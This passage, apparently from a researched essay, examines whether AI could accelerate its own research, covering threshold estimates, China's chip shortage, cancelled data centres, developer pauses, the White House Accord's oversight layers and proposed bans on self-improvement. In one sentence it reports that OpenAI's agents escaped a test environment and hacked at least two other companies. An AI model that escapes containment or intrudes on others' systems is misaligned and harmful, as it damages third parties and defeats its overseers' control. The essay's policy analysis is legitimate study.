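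Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to it had made research 15 per cent more productive. Nobody has measured that effect, so Cunningham and colleagues estimated the average gain per point from the 16-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assumed that AI had raised productivity by roughly zero with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fourfold with Opus 4.8, the figure Anthropic's staff reported. This gives ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9 per cent a point, well below the 15 per cent threshold.

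The fourfold gain is probably too high, and it refers to Mythos Preview, not Opus 4.8. It also describes only what people produce, while research effort includes experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If research effort responds to labour in that proportion, a fourfold gain in staff output multiplies research effort by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

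But an average over 16 points also would not show a recent increase in the response. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the latest eight points, it would have averaged about 17 per cent a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the response is probably increasing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The threshold itself depends heavily on how fast algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues calculate it only for the case in which efficiency and effort both triple. The other rows below apply their formula to different growth rates, including the 2.1-fold yearly gain that Gundlach and colleagues could account for:

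| Growth in algorithmic efficiency a year | Growth in research effort a year | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1-fold | 3-fold | 0.7 | 23% |
| 3-fold | 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 3-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 4-fold | 1.7 | 9% |
| 10-fold | 3-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

With tenfold growth in efficiency and threefold growth in effort, the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The 9 per cent estimate is above that, but this is not good evidence that acceleration has begun. If AI systems helped to produce the recent gains, their work should count as research effort. Effort would then have grown more than threefold, and the return would be lower. The formula also assumes steady growth, so it becomes less reliable if progress speeds up.

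The elasticity of 6.5 has its own problems. Models trained with more compute tend to be newer, so some of their higher scores may come from better methods, in which case the true threshold is higher. If Gundlach and colleagues are right about scale, better algorithms and more compute are also not interchangeable. Two of the nine economists, writing for METR, call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft.

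### Estimates that assume more automation

Chan and colleagues consider a case in which AI does all the research and the amount of AI labour rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. Progress would then accelerate if the return to research were above 1. They cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. At those returns, and with no other bottlenecks, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half.

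However, the plausible ranges for two of the three fields extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues also point out that compute was growing quickly in the period the estimates cover. Some of the gains credited to research probably came from that growth, so the return would be lower if compute stopped growing. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pre-training, and including them would raise the return.

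*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models a period in which AI does a growing share of research tasks but never all of them. In this model, progress accelerates on fixed compute only if AI improves quickly enough in two ways. It must take over more tasks, or people become the bottleneck. It must also do more work per chip on the tasks it already performs, or the developer runs short of AI labour. The return on each kind of improvement must exceed 1.

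Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for taking over tasks and 1.07 (95 per cent interval 0.45 to 2.52) for work per chip. Both returns were above 1 in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, though he warns against reading that share as a probability. The growth rate of efficiency accounts for 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs would remove only 24 per cent.

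Developers have a commercial reason to get more work from each chip, because doing so raises their gross margin and lets them run more AI researchers. But Tadepalli's model leaves out experimental compute, and his estimated return of 1.07 compares efficiency growth with growth in staff alone. If research effort grew threefold a year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for staff and chips together, the same efficiency growth would give a return of about 0.84.

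### Putting revenue back in

All of these calculations hold compute fixed, so they test whether AI could accelerate its own progress without earning its developer any money. The condition for acceleration is easier to meet when revenue is included, because the compute and data it buys also contribute to progress.

The effect could be large. Developers' revenue has grown about threefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold and training compute 4.5-fold, the index should rise by about 17 points a year. If better models caused all of the revenue growth, each point raised revenue by about 6.5 per cent. Spending that revenue on training compute would contribute 0.065 × 6.5, or about 0.42, to the sum that has to exceed one. That would leave 0.58 for the research loop to supply, and the 15 per cent threshold would fall to about 9 per cent. If better models caused half of the revenue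 growth and wider adoption the rest, the threshold would be about 12 per cent.

Spending revenue on experiments would lower these figures further, while any delay in turning money into chips would weaken the effect. Cunningham and colleagues have not made this calculation. It uses the same doubtful inputs as theirs, plus a guess about what causes sales, but it suggests that leaving out revenue could matter as much as the uncertainty about algorithms.

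To replace the guess, economists would need to know how much a developer's sales and fundraising increase when its model improves by one point. Cunningham and colleagues ask for estimates of how the cost of raising money changes as models improve, since investors supply much of the budget. They also need figures for data spending and the training compute of models released since 2024.

Developers could supply two other missing numbers by publishing how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and AI systems that do research. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, a 1 per cent increase in an input raises research effort by roughly 1 per cent multiplied by that input's share of the budget. For example, if experiments took half the budget, 1 per cent more experimental compute would raise research effort by about 0.5 per cent.

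### Forecasts

Forecasters can consider factors that no model includes, but their forecasts are weaker evidence because nobody has a record of predicting this kind of acceleration. In a pilot study published in August 2025, METR asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting other events) about effective compute, which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance that its growth rate would triple by 2029, while the superforecasters gave 8 per cent.

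In May 2026, Jack Clark forecast a 60 per cent chance that by the end of 2028 there would be an AI system able to build its own successor without human help. This doesn't contradict the panel's forecast, which was about the speed of progress rather than automation. An AI system might be able to build its successor, but no faster than people would have. Growth in effective compute could also triple while people still ran the research, if investors paid for enough chips.

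The panel also answered before the rapid improvement in coding agents in late 2025, while Clark had seen their effect inside Anthropic.

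## What happened where money, chips or permission were restricted

Most evidence about what limits AI research comes from developers that could buy more chips whenever they had the money. Chinese developers often could not, because the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In the US, local opposition has stopped some data centres, and a few developers have held back a model or interrupted training. These cases give some idea of what developers do when they have money but can't buy more compute, or when they have a reason to wait. Other things changed at the same time, so none of the cases isolates the effect of a single restriction or delay.

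### China's chip shortage

Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's largest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) estimates its capacity as equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90 per cent interval of 36,000 to 141,000. Cottier and Bye used satellite images of the cooling equipment to estimate the site's power supply, then worked out which chips Huawei could have installed. Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world, has about 14 times Horinger's capacity. Cottier and Bye expect Horinger to remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

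China has a greater shortage of chips than of data centres or customers. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts more than 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in China, compared with 56 in the US. Huawei has shelved plans to sell its AI chips around the world because Chinese demand exceeds what it can supply (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). It makes fewer and slower chips than Nvidia. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei's total output of computing power will be roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's.

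The bottleneck will probably change over the next few years. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which feeds them data quickly. Epoch AI projects that from 2026 to 2028, Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold to 11-fold as Chinese factories produce more, but its advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory will grow from nearly threefold to ninefold.

These limits weaken the revenue loop in China, because a developer that earns more can't simply order more of the best chips. It can train on Chinese chips instead, but Epoch AI expects this to cost more, partly because the software for them is unreliable. Looser US export controls could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank that favours keeping the controls, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce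 itself until 2028 or 2029.

### How far behind Chinese models are

According to Epoch AI, every model at the frontier of its capabilities index since 2023 has come from the US, and Chinese models have been seven months behind on average (range: four to 14). But Stanford University's 2026 AI Index describes the gap as "effectively closed". Business Today (2026) reports that the Stanford team found that US and Chinese models traded the lead several times after early 2025, and that Anthropic's best model was only 2.7 per cent ahead in March 2026.

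Estimates of how many months Chinese models trail American ones can vary with the test used and with the method of converting scores into months. The blogger scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that developers release models at intervals, so there is rarely an exact match to compare. If American models score 100 in January and 110 in July, a Chinese model that scores 105 in September is eight months behind when measured against the January model and two months behind when measured against the July one. Fitting a smooth curve to each country's scores gives an estimate in between.

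Even a seven-month lag is shorter than the chip shortage alone would suggest. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 points on Epoch AI's index, so a developer with equally good methods but a fourteenth of its rival's compute would score about 17 points lower, or roughly a year of recent progress. A seven-month lag corresponds to about 10 points, the gap expected from a four- to fivefold shortage of compute. Something other than compute seems to have made up for the remaining factor of three.

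That factor is very rough, since it compares two data centres in 2026 with an average lag since 2023. Developers don't use a whole data centre for one training run, and Chinese developers also had access to American chips. But better methods and help from American models could both have contributed.

### Scarcity or imitation

Chinese developers have worked on using fewer chips. In December 2024, DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. Meta had reported about 31 million hours for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which scored worse in most of the test results DeepSeek published. DeepSeek used the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia designed with slower connections between chips to comply with the first US restrictions.

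Some of V3's savings would appeal to any developer. For example, V3 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) for each token, an approach Google researchers had developed years earlier. DeepSeek's engineers also wrote code that let chips exchange data while calculating, which reduced delays from the slow connections between them. This code is better evidence that the restrictions redirected research, because a developer with ordinary H100s had less to gain from it.

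Chinese developers may now be doing something similar for domestic chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of models that need less compute, and reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. In a comment on ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, a reader says developers are redesigning their models around the limited memory speed of Huawei's chips. This is weak evidence, and the reader doesn't know whether the designs will last once the chips improve.

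But American developers, who have far more chips, have also made their models much cheaper to run, so Chinese developers might have built efficient models even without the restrictions.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI methods favour large training runs only because budgets were growing. If so, a lasting shortage of compute would slow progress less than past trends imply, because researchers would switch to methods suited to smaller runs, an example of directed technical change. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers with few chips couldn't check that a large-scale method worked even if they found one, and that university researchers already work to some extent on methods for small runs.

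China is only a partial test of this idea. Its developers had fewer chips than their American rivals but far more than a few years earlier, so they still had good reason to look for methods that work at scale. A more direct test would be to train models of several sizes with Chinese and American methods, as Gundlach and colleagues did with older designs. If scarcity redirected research, the Chinese methods should have their biggest advantage in small training runs and lose it in larger ones.

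The rival explanation is that Chinese developers kept up by learning from American models. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways to train Chinese models on American models' output. An unnamed US official told Reuters that the US government considers this the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The US government has an interest in blaming copying, and people close to the developers have an interest in playing it down.

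Without access to American models, Chinese developers should fall further behind if they depended on copying, but methods they developed themselves would still work. According to Parekh, the US government and American developers moved in November 2026 to block smuggled chips, chips rented abroad and the use of American models for training. He puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six.

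However, a model that came out in November had mostly finished training before the new measures could affect it, so the measures can't explain much of that increase. A wider gap in 2027 would also be hard to interpret, because the measures restrict chips and copying at the same time. DeepSeek's engineering shows that scarcity redirected some research, but nobody has yet shown how much of the factor of three it explains.

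Chinese developers also earn far less than OpenAI and Anthropic, which could explain part of their lag even without export controls. Still, their record suggests that a developer with modest sales can stay close behind the leaders, at least while it can learn from the leaders' work.

### Cancelled data centres

American developers can buy the best chips but need somewhere to put them. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 US data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Projects cancelled over three years were worth $85 billion. On 3 November, US voters sided against data centres in nearly all local ballot measures about them. CNBC counted 41 such measures in ten states, and Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota.

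There is little sign that this has slowed any leading AI developer. The $85 billion is less than a tenth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend, mostly on compute. After the cancellations in early 2026, Anthropic's compute costs rose by more than 75 per cent between the second and third quarters. A company that loses one site can often build at another, so the value of cancelled projects overstates the computing capacity permanently lost.

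The effect of refusals may come later, since a data centre approved before the votes can still open in 2027. Refusals would matter most if suitable sites with enough electricity became scarce, because developers would have to wait longer or pay more for each unit of compute, as Anthropic did when it needed capacity at short notice. Revenue would still rise when models improved, but it would buy less compute.

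A local ban applies to every developer that wants to build in the area, so it doesn't put one company at a disadvantage for being cautious. It does help companies that already have sites there, and it doesn't slow construction in other countries. Satellite images of Horinger, in China, show that villages were cleared for data centres, so restrictions on building in the US could gradually offset some of China's disadvantage in chips.

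### Waiting alone

In April 2026, Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly, saying it was too good at finding security flaws in software, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Holding back a model limits revenue but not research, and Anthropic's own researchers were already using Mythos. The chips that would have served customers were also free for other uses. Anthropic's revenue still more than doubled that quarter, but nobody knows how much more it would have earned if it had sold Mythos to the public.

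OpenAI went further in July, after its AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two other companies. Sam Altman said the incident forced the company to pause training (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). The pause doesn't seem to have put investors off. By late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). But because the security breach also threatened OpenAI's own business, the episode is weak evidence of whether a developer would stop because of a danger that fell mainly on other people.

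Anthropic's safety policy once included a commitment not to train any model before the company could guarantee that its safeguards would be good enough. Anthropic dropped the commitment in February 2026, according to *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026). Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop alone while competitors carried on. The models of races predict this behaviour, although Anthropic denied that it had given in to market pressure.

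### Waiting together

In June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if the other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it. It argued that one company could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front.

The condition removes the commercial cost of stopping, since rivals would stop as well. But Anthropic has not committed to pausing until someone builds a way to verify that rivals have stopped. That will be difficult because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. An agreement would also have to specify what triggers a pause, what ends it, and who decides. Anthropic notes that governments have verified arms treaties before, but took decades to build the necessary systems and trust.

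Anthropic made the proposal days after it filed confidentially to go public, and critics have suggested that the proposal was partly publicity. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused the company of using safety to win regulations that would slow its rivals. These suspicions are reasonable, because a company risks little by making a conditional offer if the condition will never be met.

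But people at rival companies want something similar. In July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one becomes necessary. According to Fortune (2026), the signatories include Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. They would have less reason to ask for government help if they thought their companies could slow down on their own.

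### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, now part of SpaceX, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that this monitoring works, hire an independent auditor, and send the reports to a committee of independent board members.

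The companies later agreed on dates. By 31 December 2026 they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they aim to hold the first board committee meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the pledges are voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

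The Accord applies to all six companies, which should make it easier for each to accept the burden. But it doesn't limit how much compute they buy or how far they use AI in research, and it creates no legal penalty for breaking a promise. An auditor might persuade a company to delay a release but can't require it to. Amodei called the agreement only "a start".

Auditors could still make a later pause easier to arrange. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms can sustain a slower pace if they learn quickly when a rival speeds up, and auditors could tell them by sharing some of what they see. Under the Accord, however, auditors report to each company's own board, so rivals would learn very little.

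### Banning self-improvement

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. It has not become law. According to Reason, a magazine critical of the bill, Casar said in November that a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement would be a priority in the next Congress.

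The narrower ban would restrict the use of AI in research, so its effect would depend on how Congress defined recursive self-improvement. A ban on AI that builds its successor without human help would not affect anything developers do today. If the ban covered any AI contribution to better models, developers would have to stop using the coding tools they sell to everyone else. A rule between these extremes would have to separate research code from other code, though the same engineers often write both with the same model.

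The growth model with revenue gives a rough way to compare such measures. In the invented example from earlier, the research loop contributed 0.6 and the two revenue terms together contributed 0.45. The total of 1.05 was just enough for progress to accelerate.

| Measure | What it restricts | Who must comply | New total |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Nothing directly | Six signatories | 1.05 |
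| Release limits that halve revenue's response to better models | Revenue | One developer, or all under a law | 0.83 |
| A stop to all growth in compute | Inputs | Every developer in the area covered | 0.6 |
| A complete ban on AI in AI research | The research loop | Every developer the law covers | 0.45 or less |

In this example, progress would continue but slow down under any of the last three. If the research loop contributed 1.2 instead of 0.6, limits on revenue or compute would no longer prevent acceleration. A complete ban on AI in research still would, but developers would then have the strongest reason to break it.

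The main argument for slowing down is that safety research and public institutions need time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that sudden gains in capability leave less time to set up safeguards, and that rapid change may make it harder for workers to adjust. A rule that applied to all developers would also help those that want to be careful but fear losing customers.

Opponents of a pause argue first that if American developers stopped for a year and Chinese developers did not, a seven-month lead could disappear. Evidence from the chip shortage makes this less certain, because Chinese developers have much less compute and would have no new American models to learn from. But they wouldn't need to match American compute to catch up with models that had stopped improving, so a long pause would be risky without China's agreement.

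Axios reports that about 40 per cent of the value of the US stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so a pause in AI development could hurt many people who have never used it. A pause would also delay any benefits the next models might bring to medicine or science. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, thinks there is no chance of a slowdown because Musk "would never slow down".

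If a pause stopped research but let developers keep buying chips, they would have far more compute when it ended, and the next models might improve very suddenly. Limiting chip purchases as well would avoid this, but would also limit the compute available to customers and safety researchers.
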